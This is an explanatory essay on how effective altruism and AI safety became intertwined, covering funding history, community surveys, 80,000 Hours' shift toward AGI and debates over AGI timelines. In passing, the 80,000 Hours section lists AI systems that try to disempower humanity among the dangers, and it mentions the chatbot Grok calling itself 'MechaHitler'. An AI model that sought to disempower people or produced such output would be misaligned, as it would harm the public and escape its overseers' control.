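# Effective altruism and AI safety: the debate over how closely the two should be tied, since the rise of large language models

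## Effective altruism, AI safety and their shared history

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. AI safety is the technical, policy and advocacy work that aims to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. People can take part in either without the other, for example by donating to malaria charities or by working to make AI systems controllable. But the two have shared funders, staff and conferences for years, and since late 2022 people in both have argued over whether they should continue to.

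### The movement and its causes

A group of Oxford academics gave effective altruism its name in 2011. *Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on the movement's website, says that tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply the idea. It describes them as sharing a set of principles for choosing among projects. They take seriously that some projects do a hundred times more good than others, give no extra weight to people who live nearby or are similar to them, try to stay ready to change their minds, and accept that money spent on one problem can't be spent on another. These principles don't mention AI, malaria or any other specific problem, and the introduction says the movement's focus "could easily change".

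People in EA call a broad problem of this kind a cause area. Four of them matter for what follows:

- **Global health and development.** GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, estimates that insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average. Governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save one.
- **Farm animal welfare.** Nearly 10 billion land animals a year live and die in American factory farms. Advocacy to end the practice gets about $97 million a year in the US, and pet shelters get around $5 billion.
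- **Biosecurity**, which means preventing pandemics, whether natural or engineered. The US has spent around $8 billion a year on this, against some $280 billion on counterterrorism.
- **AI safety.** A few thousand researchers work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to further human values. Hundreds of thousands, possibly millions, work on making the systems more powerful.

In each case the pitch has the same shape, a very large problem beside a small budget. That comes from the test EA uses for cause prioritisation, the comparison of cause areas to see where extra money or work does the most good. It asks about scale (how many individuals a problem affects, and how badly), neglectedness (how few resources the problem already gets) and tractability (how far more resources would help). One common way of writing the test multiplies three ratios:

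$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}}}_{\text{scale}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more resources}}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

The intermediate terms cancel, which leaves the good that one more dollar does. An extra $1 million enlarges a $10 million field by 10 per cent and a $1 billion field by 0.1 per cent, so if the other two factors are equal, it does a hundred times as much good in the small field. A cause can therefore fall in the ranking just because other people start funding it, even if it is as serious as before.

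The test can be applied to lead poisoning with fairly solid numbers. Coefficient Giving (2025), the best-known foundation associated with EA, attributes around a million deaths a year to lead, and puts philanthropic spending against it at only $10–15 million a year before the foundation and its partners started a fund. There is also evidence that the problem is tractable. After a 2019 study found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric, the food regulator acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30 per cent. AI safety has no comparable figures, because its scale depends on the chance of an event that has not happened, and nobody can yet measure how much a given piece of research lowers that chance.

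The ideas of existential risk and longtermism also help explain why many people in EA still rank AI safety highly. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. For someone who accepts longtermism, even a small reduction in an existential risk can outweigh very large benefits to people alive today.

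### The organisations

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) recruits and supports people around EA ideas as a whole, through local groups, conferences and an online forum. 80,000 Hours, named after the number of working hours in a typical career, advises people on how to do good with their jobs. It has ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and in 2025 it turned its main effort to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do almost any intellectual task about as well as a skilled person.

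Most of the money in this history comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It has helped the couple give away over $4 billion. Their fortune has paid for malaria prevention, campaigns against caging hens and a large part of AI safety, and this shared funding is a major reason the three causes belong to one movement.

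### Which fields existed before EA

Global health work predates effective altruism (EA). Governments set up the World Health Organization in 1948, and charities, aid agencies and health ministries were fighting malaria long before people in Oxford came up with the name "effective altruism". Animal advocacy is older still. EA brought both fields money and a habit of comparing results, but both would continue without it.

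In September 2023, Barnes (2023) sketched EA and its causes as overlapping circles in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*. A reader replied that the sketch made EA far too large a part of global health. The reader estimated that EA had spent about $400 million on global health and development in 2021, while the world's development assistance for health came to nearly $70 billion. EA's spending was equal to about 0.6 per cent of that total. The reader called the estimate crude, and the EA figure includes some development work outside health. A second reader pointed out that counting other aid, remittances and poor countries' own spending would make EA's share smaller still. EA's share remains small under any plausible correction, so a global health specialist who tires of EA can work elsewhere in the field.

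AI safety's origins are partly separate from EA's. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute first aimed to speed up the arrival of AGI, but changed course in 2005 after its staff concluded that a machine far more intelligent than people might wipe them out. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute to study existential risks, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the concern to a wide audience. The rationalist community, a subculture devoted to reasoning better, formed around Yudkowsky's essays and the website LessWrong, and regularly discussed the danger from AI. Both institutes and LessWrong were running before EA had a name.

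Campos and Schiff date EA's rise in AI safety to 2015 and 2016, when influence over the field passed from MIRI's circle to people closer to EA, including the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano and the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky. The newcomers were less pessimistic. They expected AI to improve gradually rather than in one sudden leap, and they saw the technical problems as hard but workable, so they thought it made sense to run experiments on existing systems and to work inside AI companies.

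By then the communities overlapped so much that outsiders could treat them as one. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a scholarly analysis, groups several communities under one umbrella, which pass on their ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. According to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published by the AI news outlet Transformer, EA is a small part of the work on its older causes, global health and animal welfare, but dominates AI safety, partly because it took up the subject so early. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the assessment does not come from a hostile outsider.

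Early money for AI safety also came from the technology investors Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. The claim that EA dominates holds for work on catastrophic risk, but much less well for concern about AI in general. AI ethics, a neighbouring field that deals with matters such as discrimination and surveillance, grew up largely apart from EA and has often been at odds with it.

### The early grants

Open Philanthropy published its reasons for many of its grants, which makes the early funding unusually easy to follow. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, invited research proposals with money from a $10 million donation by Musk, and nearly 300 applicants responded. The $6 million set aside for the round was not enough to fund all the good proposals, so Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, and the round paid for 37 projects. Open Philanthropy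 valued both the research and the effect of a first formal call for proposals on academics who might otherwise never have considered the subject. This is an example of field-building, which means recruiting and supporting people to work in a field, whether or not they hold EA ideas.

The following year Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority. Karnofsky, who ran the organisation at the time, made the case in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* using the three criteria. On importance, he saw at least a 10 per cent chance that within 20 years AI would bring a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, which could be catastrophic if someone misused the technology or it went badly wrong by accident. On neglectedness, he found only a few organisations working on the risk, most of which were connected to EA and had little contact with mainstream AI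 researchers. Tractability had long been his biggest doubt, because work on such a distant technology could easily be futile. His doubt eased because he had learned of concrete technical problems that researchers could start on at once, and because he thought that enlarging the field might be useful even if its first results were not.

Karnofsky also warned that his advisers and the EA community might be an "echo chamber" whose members reinforced one another's sense of the subject's importance, a concern that has persisted ever since. To check, his team approached 35 AI researchers, of whom 25 talked. The team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected, but a few prominent researchers whom it suspected of deep scepticism declined to speak, so the check missed some of the people most likely to disagree.

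The same difficulty shows in Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, in 2016. Open Philanthropy had its advisers and eight outside academics review the institute's recent papers, and was unimpressed. It judged the total output to be about what it might expect from a bright, unsupervised graduate student in one to three years. It decided against $1.5 million a year and gave $500,000. Its reasons for giving included MIRI's early work in spelling out the alignment problem, the scarcity of anyone else working on it full-time, and MIRI's closeness to the funder's own values, "particularly with respect to effective altruism". Membership of the same movement thus counted in favour of a grantee whose research the funder doubted. A year later Open Philanthropy made a larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017).

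Some of the money went outside the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) records a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch a centre under Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. The hope was that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish AI safety within mainstream computer science.

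The largest early grant went to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the foundation gave OpenAI $30 million over three years in March 2017, and Karnofsky took a seat on its board. The foundation cared more about having a say in how OpenAI handled safety than about what the money would buy. It also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei later left OpenAI to start Anthropic, a rival AI company. People in the field still disagree about the grant. Campos and Schiff report that critics believe it helped OpenAI speed up the technology those critics feared, while defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, so the grant changed little except the funder's influence.

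Open Philanthropy had granted a total of $330 million to the field by 2023, by Campos and Schiff's count. For a decade, then, someone who wanted to work on catastrophic risk from AI would usually have encountered EA, at least through its funding.

### November 2022

Two unrelated events then occurred in November 2022. On 11 November FTX, a large cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy after its customers tried to withdraw money it did not have. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among EA's leading donors and its most famous adherent, and his foundation had begun making large grants for AI safety and other causes. That funding disappeared, and EA came under hostile scrutiny. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, and within months AI safety, previously a subject for a few specialists, had the attention of the general public and governments.

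On the day ChatGPT came out, *Wired* published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, an attack by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on AI ethics. Gebru (2022) noted the attention that EA was getting over the Bankman-Fried scandal and complained that too few people had noticed EA's hold on AI research.

These events gave people in EA reasons both to move closer to AI safety and to move away from it. AI safety could now attract support without EA. In 2023 prominent researchers and executives signed a public letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People who had never heard of EA joined the field, and funders moved money towards policy. Anyone who had chosen the cause because almost nobody else was working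 on it had to reconsider that choice. But faster progress in AI also made the danger look nearer, which many in EA saw as a reason to put more into the cause. The EA name had once helped the field gain support, but people working in AI safety might now prefer not to use it.

The debate since then has mixed together three questions. How much of EA's money, staff and attention should go to AI? Should EA and AI safety share institutions, such as student groups, conferences and career advice? Should they share a name? Answering one does not settle the others. A person may believe that most EA money should go to AI safety and still want the field to have its own conferences, where people can feel welcome without holding a view on charity. Someone else may want the two to share a funder and an office, but not the name "effective altruism".

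## How much of effective altruism is about AI, and how to measure it

People who say that AI "dominates" effective altruism can mean at least four things: that most members rank it first among causes, that the people who run EA organisations want most resources to go to it, that conferences and courses are mostly about it, or that it gets most of the money. The figures for these differ widely, and the funding figures have changed fastest.

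Complaints about EA's focus on AI are fairly common. A survey of the EA community that ran from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024 drew 398 responses. Average satisfaction with the community was 6.77 out of 10, slightly below the 6.99 of late 2022, just after FTX collapsed. Of the 304 people who explained what bothered them, 16 per cent (about 50 people) cited too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism as a very important reason. Leadership (20 per cent), diversity and inclusion (19 per cent) and scandals (18 per cent) came up about as often. The most common answer, at 22 per cent, was how EA prioritises causes, but that category includes most of the complaints about AI, so adding the two figures would count many people twice. People who had already left EA over its focus on AI were unlikely to take part.

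In September 2023 the organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting of senior people in EA community building and field-building, invited ordinary members to share their views in a survey. Michel Justen, one of the organisers, summarised the 36 replies. Some respondents felt that discussion of AI safety had taken over EA and made it a difficult place for people working on anything else. Justen thought the respondents were probably unrepresentative, because the organisers had advertised the survey in only one forum post.

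The 2024 EA Survey, a much larger study, found a hint of the same discontent. Satisfaction averaged 7.11 out of 10 and was higher among people who gave AI a higher priority. For global health, however, satisfaction peaked among those who gave it a middling priority and dropped among its strongest supporters. The survey can't show that AI was the reason, and global health's supporters were about as likely as other members to expect to stay.

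### What members want

In the 2024 survey, about 1,850 people rated each cause on a five-point scale, from no resources to top priority. Ballan summarises the results in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* for Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that runs the survey. Around 70 per cent rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and around 70 per cent did the same for global health and poverty. Slightly more people called AI risks the top priority, at 35 per cent compared with 30 per cent for global health and poverty. For biosecurity, 62 per cent gave one of the two highest ratings, mostly the second highest. Members were more divided on animal welfare, which 21 per cent called the top priority and nearly half rated below near-top.

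Ratings like these are an imperfect measure of dominance because respondents can give several causes their highest rating. They measure how widely members accept a cause, but not what members would give up for it. In the 2022 survey, which had roughly 3,000 respondents, 26 per cent gave their highest rating both to a longtermist cause and to one that helps people in the near term. Another 38 per cent gave it only to a longtermist cause, and 21 per cent only to a near-term human one.

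To find out what share of EA's resources members want to go to AI, researchers have to ask them to divide a fixed budget. In 2024 the average member allocated 36.6 per cent to near-term work for humans, 35.0 per cent to longtermist causes, 24.3 per cent to near-term work for animals and 10 per cent to everything else. (These averages are approximate, since they add up to about 106.) The longtermist share covers pandemics and other global catastrophes as well as AI. The best figure for AI alone comes from a supplementary survey of about 600 members in the winter of 2023–24, though not all of them answered every question. They allocated 23.2 per cent to AI risk, compared with 29.7 per cent to global health and development and 18.7 per cent to farm animals.

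Members who are more involved in EA want more for longtermist causes, which include AI safety. In 2024, those who described themselves as highly engaged allocated 38.9 per cent to longtermist causes and 29.6 per cent to near-term human causes, while the less engaged allocated 29.7 and 45.8 per cent. No other characteristic the researchers examined, including age and gender, predicted priorities as strongly. Moss and Schmiess had already found in the 2020 survey that support for longtermist causes rose with engagement. Involvement may change people's minds, or people who care about AI may find more reasons to stay involved. Either way, newcomers mostly meet organisers and staff, so they will overestimate how much the average member prioritises AI.

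The trend also favours AI. Global health and poverty was far ahead in the first survey, in 2015, but AI drew level with it in 2024. Most causes gained support until 2020, and several have lost it since, with climate change and mental health at their lowest recorded levels in 2024. Only AI risks and animal welfare have risen steadily since they first appeared in the survey. Some of this may reflect changes in who answers the survey. Rethink Priorities ran no EA Survey in 2025, so the latest answers predate 80,000 Hours' shift in focus to AGI and the steepest growth in AI funding.

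The supplementary survey also provides some evidence of what would happen if EA dropped a cause. Most respondents said that EA's ideas had drawn them in more than its specific causes had. But 31.5 per cent thought they probably would not have joined if EA had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time, while 57.2 per cent thought it at least probable that they would have. The question covered every cause, so the result counts against abandoning malaria as much as against abandoning AI. People are also not very reliable judges of what they would have done years ago.

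### What leaders want

The figure that best fits the complaint comes from a survey sent to 45 people before the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum, including senior staff at Open Philanthropy, CEA and 80,000 Hours. Of the 41 who completed it, 38 answered a question about what percentage of the EA community's resources should go to each of several goals over the next five years. On average, they gave 47 per cent to reducing existential risk from AI, 14 per cent to helping humans in the near term, 12 per cent to helping animals and 12 per cent to pandemics. All routes to reducing existential risk together came to about 65 per cent.

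That is twice the share for AI that members chose a few months later. Respondents disagreed a lot, though. The standard deviation for AI was 18 percentage points, so answers of 30 or 65 per cent were not unusual. The organisers warned against reading the results as "the views of EA", and noted that the group had no particular expertise in allocating resources. Some respondents also objected to giving a single percentage for all resources, because the right split for money may be quite different from the right split for the movement's most committed people.

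Another reason for caution is that the respondents did not form their opinions independently. On a scale from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference), they rated their organisations' deference to Open Philanthropy's priorities at 4.4 on average. The forum can also reinforce its own conclusions. Zach Robinson, writing soon after he became CEA's chief executive, worried that people might cite its surveys to justify more focus on existential risk, leading organisers to invite more people who work on it, who would then fill in the next survey.

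The same organisers, Justen, Base and Li, put a similar question to 54 AI safety experts at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, and 19 replied. They told the experts to assume that 30 per cent of EA's money and talent already went to AI safety, and asked what the share should be over the next one to two years. Several wanted a larger share, and the answers ranged from about 20 per cent to about 100. One respondent suggested cutting the share to 25 per cent because the way the field was spending its latest money was not very exciting, while another could imagine anything from a little less than the current share to all of it. Justen and colleagues cautioned that the sample represents only AI safety experts whom experienced CEA staff know well. Telling respondents to assume 30 per cent may also have biased the answers towards that figure.

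A year later the leaders' average for AI was much lower. Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 attendees of the 2024 forum, who on average gave AI 26.8 per cent of financial resources over the next five years, global health 15.7 per cent and farm animal welfare 14.7 per cent. The two surveys are hard to compare, so the drop is weak evidence that leaders had come to favour AI less. The 2024 list was longer and had a separate entry for building EA and related communities, which got 10.2 per cent. In 2023 respondents could count that work towards whichever goal it served, including AI. The respondents also differed, because the 2024 organisers chose attendees partly with branding and funding decisions in mind, and some worked in communications or fundraising.

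When Rethink Priorities asked the same 25 people about broad categories, they gave longtermist causes 45.2 per cent, animals 23.8 per cent and near-term human causes 22.6 per cent. Their longtermist share was about ten points higher than the members', while their share for animals was almost the same. Individual answers for AI ranged from about 5 to 45 per cent. The 2024 group was also significantly less inclined than the previous group to promote AI safety above other EA ideas, but with samples this small, a change in who was invited could explain the difference.

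### What the conferences and courses cover

Robinson published a breakdown of the main-stage programme at CEA's 2023 EA Global conferences, the movement's largest regular gatherings. Thirty-three per cent of the content was on subjects that cut across causes, such as career skills or how to compare problems. Of the rest, 64 per cent was on reducing existential risk, 21 per cent on global health and development, and 15 per cent on animal welfare.

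Existential risk accounted for 64 per cent of the main-stage content about particular causes, but less than half of the whole main-stage programme. Cause-specific content made up 67 per cent of that programme, so existential risk took up about 43 per cent of it (0.67 × 0.64), compared with 14 per cent for global health and 10 per cent for animals. Not all of the existential risk content was about AI, since the category also includes engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The breakdown also leaves out smaller sessions and private meetings.

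CEA's introductory course is more evenly divided. Its first three weeks use global health and animal welfare to explain why some efforts do far more good than others and whose interests count. The next three cover longtermism, risks from AI and the idea that this may be the most important century in history. The last part covers less common causes and how to put the ideas into practice.

The 64 per cent is close to the 65 per cent of resources that forum invitees wanted for existential risk that summer, and far above what members chose. This is partly because, as Robinson wrote, CEA had historically shown some deference to heavily engaged people in key roles. He added that most of CEA's funding came from an Open Philanthropy team that works mainly on risks from new technologies, and that he would have felt wrong spending it on a conference purely about animal welfare. He rejected the idea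 that CEA should copy members' priorities from a survey, because some members have thought about the question much more than others, and because CEA exists to improve the world rather than to satisfy its members. Robinson thus acknowledged the imbalance and defended it. He expected AI safety to keep getting more attention than any other single cause, but worried that this could go too far.

### Where the money and the jobs are

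Funding is the hardest of the four to measure, partly because people disagree about what counts as EA money. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), which tries to add up published grants by cause, shows how easily such a count can go wrong. Its first version suggested that EA grantmaking had been shrinking since 2022 and that AI was now displacing global health. Readers then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's public database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, and that GiveWell expected to grant about $155 million more than the analysis assumed. With better data, the overall decline disappeared, and the author withdrew some of the conclusions. One reader raised a problem that better data would not fix, which is that many different foundations support charities EA favours, and most of what might be called EA funding could come from donors that no such tally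 includes.

The broadest estimate for 2025 comes from Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Moore (2026) estimated that more than 70 organisations moved about $2 billion in 2025. Global health received the largest share, roughly half, and animal welfare received about 10 per cent. About 30 per cent went to reducing global catastrophic risks, up from 20 per cent in 2024. AI's share must be below 30 per cent, because the catastrophic-risk category also includes biosecurity.

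The result depends heavily on two organisations. GiveWell moved about $490 million, all of it to global health, and many of its donors may have no other connection with EA. Coefficient Giving moved about $1 billion, half of it to catastrophic risks. Moore estimates that if Coefficient Giving is excluded, the share for catastrophic risks is about 10 per cent, down from 20 per cent the year before. If GiveWell is excluded as well, the share is about 20 per cent, down from 30. These figures are rough, and several funders with an interest in AI did not supply theirs. Still, Coefficient Giving seems to account for most of the recent growth in AI's share of EA money.

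According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Moore puts the foundation's total giving for 2024 at about $650 million, which makes AI's share about 26 per cent. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) gives a total of just over $1 billion for 2025, so AI received about a third. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, has a somewhat higher estimate of $400 million for AI that year.

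Coefficient Giving's total for 2026 is not yet known, but it can be estimated indirectly. GiveWell said that the foundation had set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations that year, and that this would probably be a little over 10 per cent of the foundation's total giving. That implies a planned total of $1.6 to $1.7 billion, of which $1 billion for AI would be around 60 per cent. The foundation has since increased its planned giving to global health and farm animals too, so AI's real share may be lower, though $1 billion would still be half of a $2 billion total.

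If Coefficient Giving spends $1 billion on AI and the $150 million it has already committed to biosecurity in 2026, and all other giving in Moore's tally stays at its 2025 level, catastrophic risks would rise from 30 per cent of the total to about 47 per cent. Growth in other causes would lower that share, and growth at other AI funders would raise it. The *AI safety funder bulletin* extrapolates that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, may move $350 million to AI safety in 2026, up from $60 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) calculates from 89 grantees that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, was already giving about 86 per cent of its money to AI in 2025. Some new money for AI safety does not belong in an EA total, such as the $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation in 2026, because that foundation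 did not come out of the movement.

AI was also the most common cause that people worked on in the 2024 EA Survey. Of the roughly 630 respondents who worked for EA organisations or directly on EA causes, 42 per cent said their work involved AI risks, 31 per cent building the EA movement, 19 per cent global health and 18 per cent animal welfare. Respondents could name more than one cause.

### Which kind of dominance the figures support

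The table sets the percentages side by side. The categories don't match exactly, so small differences mean little.

| Measure | AI alone | AI and other existential or longtermist causes | Near-term human causes | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' preferred split, winter 2023–24 (about 600) | 23% | 39% | 30% | 24% |
| Members' preferred split, 2024 (up to 1,850) | – | 35% | 37% | 24% |
| Leaders' preferred split, 2023 (38) | 47% | 74% | 14% | 12% |
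| Leaders' preferred split, 2024 (25) | 27% | 45% | 23% | 24% |
| EA Global main stages, 2023 | – | 43% | 14% | 10% |
| Money moved by EA-related organisations, 2025 | – | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Money moved by Coefficient Giving, 2025 | about 35% | 50% | 35% | 10% |

If "dominates" means that AI gets more than half, the claim that AI dominates effective altruism is plausible only for Coefficient Giving's spending in 2026. If it means that AI is the largest single cause, the claim is true of leaders in both years and of jobs, and very probably of conference programmes. It is false of members, who would give global health at least as much, and it was false of the movement's total funding in 2025. People who feel that AI has taken over are mostly describing their experience of attending events, applying for jobs or looking for large grants, and their impression is reasonable in those settings.

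The gap between preferred and actual funding is widest for animals. Members and the 2024 leaders both wanted animals to get about 24 per cent of resources, but animals got about 10 per cent of the money. In 2025, global health received a larger share than either group wanted, and catastrophic risks received a smaller share. As of that year, animal advocates had a better case than global health workers for saying that EA neglected their cause, but it was not clear that AI was the reason.

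## The argument for putting AI first, and the change of course at 80,000 Hours

Measuring how much of effective altruism is about AI doesn't settle how much of it should be. People who want AI to come first rely on five claims:

1. AGI may arrive soon.
2. Its risks are very large and include human extinction.
3. Extra effort now can change the outcome.
4. People in EA are well placed to make that effort.
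5. Anyone who believes all this should act on it, even if other causes lose out.

Some of the critics who work on AI agree about the danger and the opportunity but deny that an organisation serving the whole movement should drop other causes.

80,000 Hours (2026) makes much the same argument in its current strategy. It expects AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work "likely by 2040", and possibly much sooner. The dangers it lists include coups, extremely powerful weapons and AI systems that try to disempower humanity. It says only a few thousand people work on the problem, and thinks they can influence the laws and norms around AI because these are still forming. It acted on this reasoning in March 2025 by staking its staff, audience and reputation on AI, which makes its decision a good test of the argument.

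### What 80,000 Hours changed and what it kept

Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, announced that the organisation he runs would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. He argued that AGI by 2030 had become plausible, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier, that governments and companies had not yet fixed the rules for it, and that 80,000 Hours could help more people use that opportunity. He also admitted that the organisation didn't have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, which it wanted to do before covering other topics.

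Two weeks later Bowerman described the tentative plans for each programme.

| Programme | Before | Plan from April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast | About 40% of main episodes on AI over two years | About 80% |
| Website | Articles on many causes | New articles only where they bear on AGI; old ones stay online |
| One-to-one advice | Already favoured people interested in AI | Same range of problems, higher bar for applicants not focused on AI |
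| Job board | Jobs in several causes | Higher bar for jobs outside AI, and less staff time spent finding them |
| Headhunting | Focused on AI | No change |

The new focus is wider than "AI only". Bowerman wrote that staff would ask how much a piece of work helps AI go better, rather than how closely it relates to AI, which leaves room for work on pandemics and nuclear weapons. He also had the website keep sending new visitors to the career guide, which teaches general principles for choosing a career. He described the organisation as still cause-impartial, meaning it picks causes by how much good it can do and would switch if the evidence changed.

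The podcast and the articles changed most. Luisa Rodriguez, one of the podcast's hosts, counted about 12 episodes on AI among the 38 released in 2024, and concluded that this was too few given the urgency the team felt. She was sad to give up most episodes on subjects like global health and wild animal suffering, but she endorsed the decision.

Some readers objected to the lack of warning. In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, a newcomer writing as BiologyTranslated argued that notice would have given other organisations time to fill the gap. They had moved from clinical medicine to biosecurity after browsing the site's list of problems. A commenter replied that the announcement only made official what had long been true, and that young people could make better decisions when an organisation was blunt about its priorities. BiologyTranslated was partly persuaded.

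### How the change has turned out

Few results have been published. As of September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews* listed no update later than the one for the second half of 2025. That update, *Half-year update*, reports that the organisation had grown to 50 staff. In May 2026 it was advertising eight more positions, according to Koehler, who runs its website. A survey of 91 organisations found about 181 new hires and other placements from the job board. Among the 45 that gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about 21 per cent of the top candidates, although more weak candidates were applying than in 2024. One video, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", passed three million views. But the job board missed its target for clicks in the last quarter of 2025, and website visits fell, mainly because the organisation had cut back some of its marketing.

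These figures measure reach better than benefit. The placements cover every cause on the job board, and some of the people placed would have found similar work anyway. There is also no way to tell how the old strategy would have done over the same period, when interest in AI was rising everywhere. 80,000 Hours (2025) itself warned that its review of 2023 to mid-2025 was "more positively framed than it otherwise would be", partly because difficulties are harder to write about clearly.

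80,000 Hours still gives some attention to other problems. In September 2026 the menu on its *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* gave AI careers their own entry, but still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among the core problems. The new edition of the career guide, due from Penguin Random House in May 2026, kept its general subject and added two chapters on AI. The organisation has also started addressing people who will never change jobs. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) suggested projects for the general public, on the theory that governments would act if voters cared more. Critics feared most that fewer people would get involved in other causes, and nobody has published figures on that.

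### Is AGI coming soon?

To support the 2030 date, Bowerman cited the forecasting website Metaculus, where the aggregate forecast for AGI had moved from the late 2050s to about 2030 in three years. David Mathers, a commenter, objected that the question was not really about AGI. An AI system could meet its criteria by passing tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car and imitating a person. None of this would show that it could do a job lasting weeks, or learn new tasks as quickly as a person does. Bowerman agreed that the question was "a mediocre proxy" and said he had included it to show how far forecasts had moved. Internally, 80,000 Hours followed Google DeepMind researchers and defined AGI as a system that does at least as well as half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

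80,000 Hours has since pushed its date for AGI back. Until January 2026, its own version of the announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, referred to AGI by 2030, but it now refers to the next decade. A footnote explains that the organisation thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and gives neither period a probability above 50%.

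Opinion soon reversed. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) said he had recorded a video on why so many experts had come to expect AGI later, but the mood changed before he published it. By the summer, models could finish software tasks that take a professional a full day, which answers part of Mathers's complaint. Anthropic also reported that its model Claude was writing 80 per cent of the company's code. Wiblin still found the evidence less decisive than it looked. As of July, AI agents did much worse at messy work, such as running a real shop, than at neatly defined tasks.

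Stronger evidence came on 5 November, when METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, called the assessment a strong reason to expect AI research to be fully automated sooner, because the speed-up was much greater than he had realised.

Later that month METR analysed new data from OpenAI on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The data covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

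There are several reasons not to extend that line into the future. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Much of the jump could therefore come from OpenAI applying a backlog of ordinary research and accumulated computing power all at once. If so, the pace should drop when the backlog runs out. Loss also captures only part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explained that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Two broader indices of capability show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a news report written by AI. METR's researchers have offered only a tentative explanation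 for the mismatch.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made a related point in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) about one of those indices, which combines many benchmarks. The writer read the data as showing that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when companies started training models to reason at length, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Since each company sped up once, Anthropic's acceleration may be the same one-off gain arriving later rather than a sign of AI speeding up its own development. Epoch AI, a research group, also found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, though one of its four measures showed none.

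Outside forecasters gave much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records of prediction. This is a much higher bar than matching half of skilled adults on many tasks. The panel also answered in April and May, before most of the evidence above existed.

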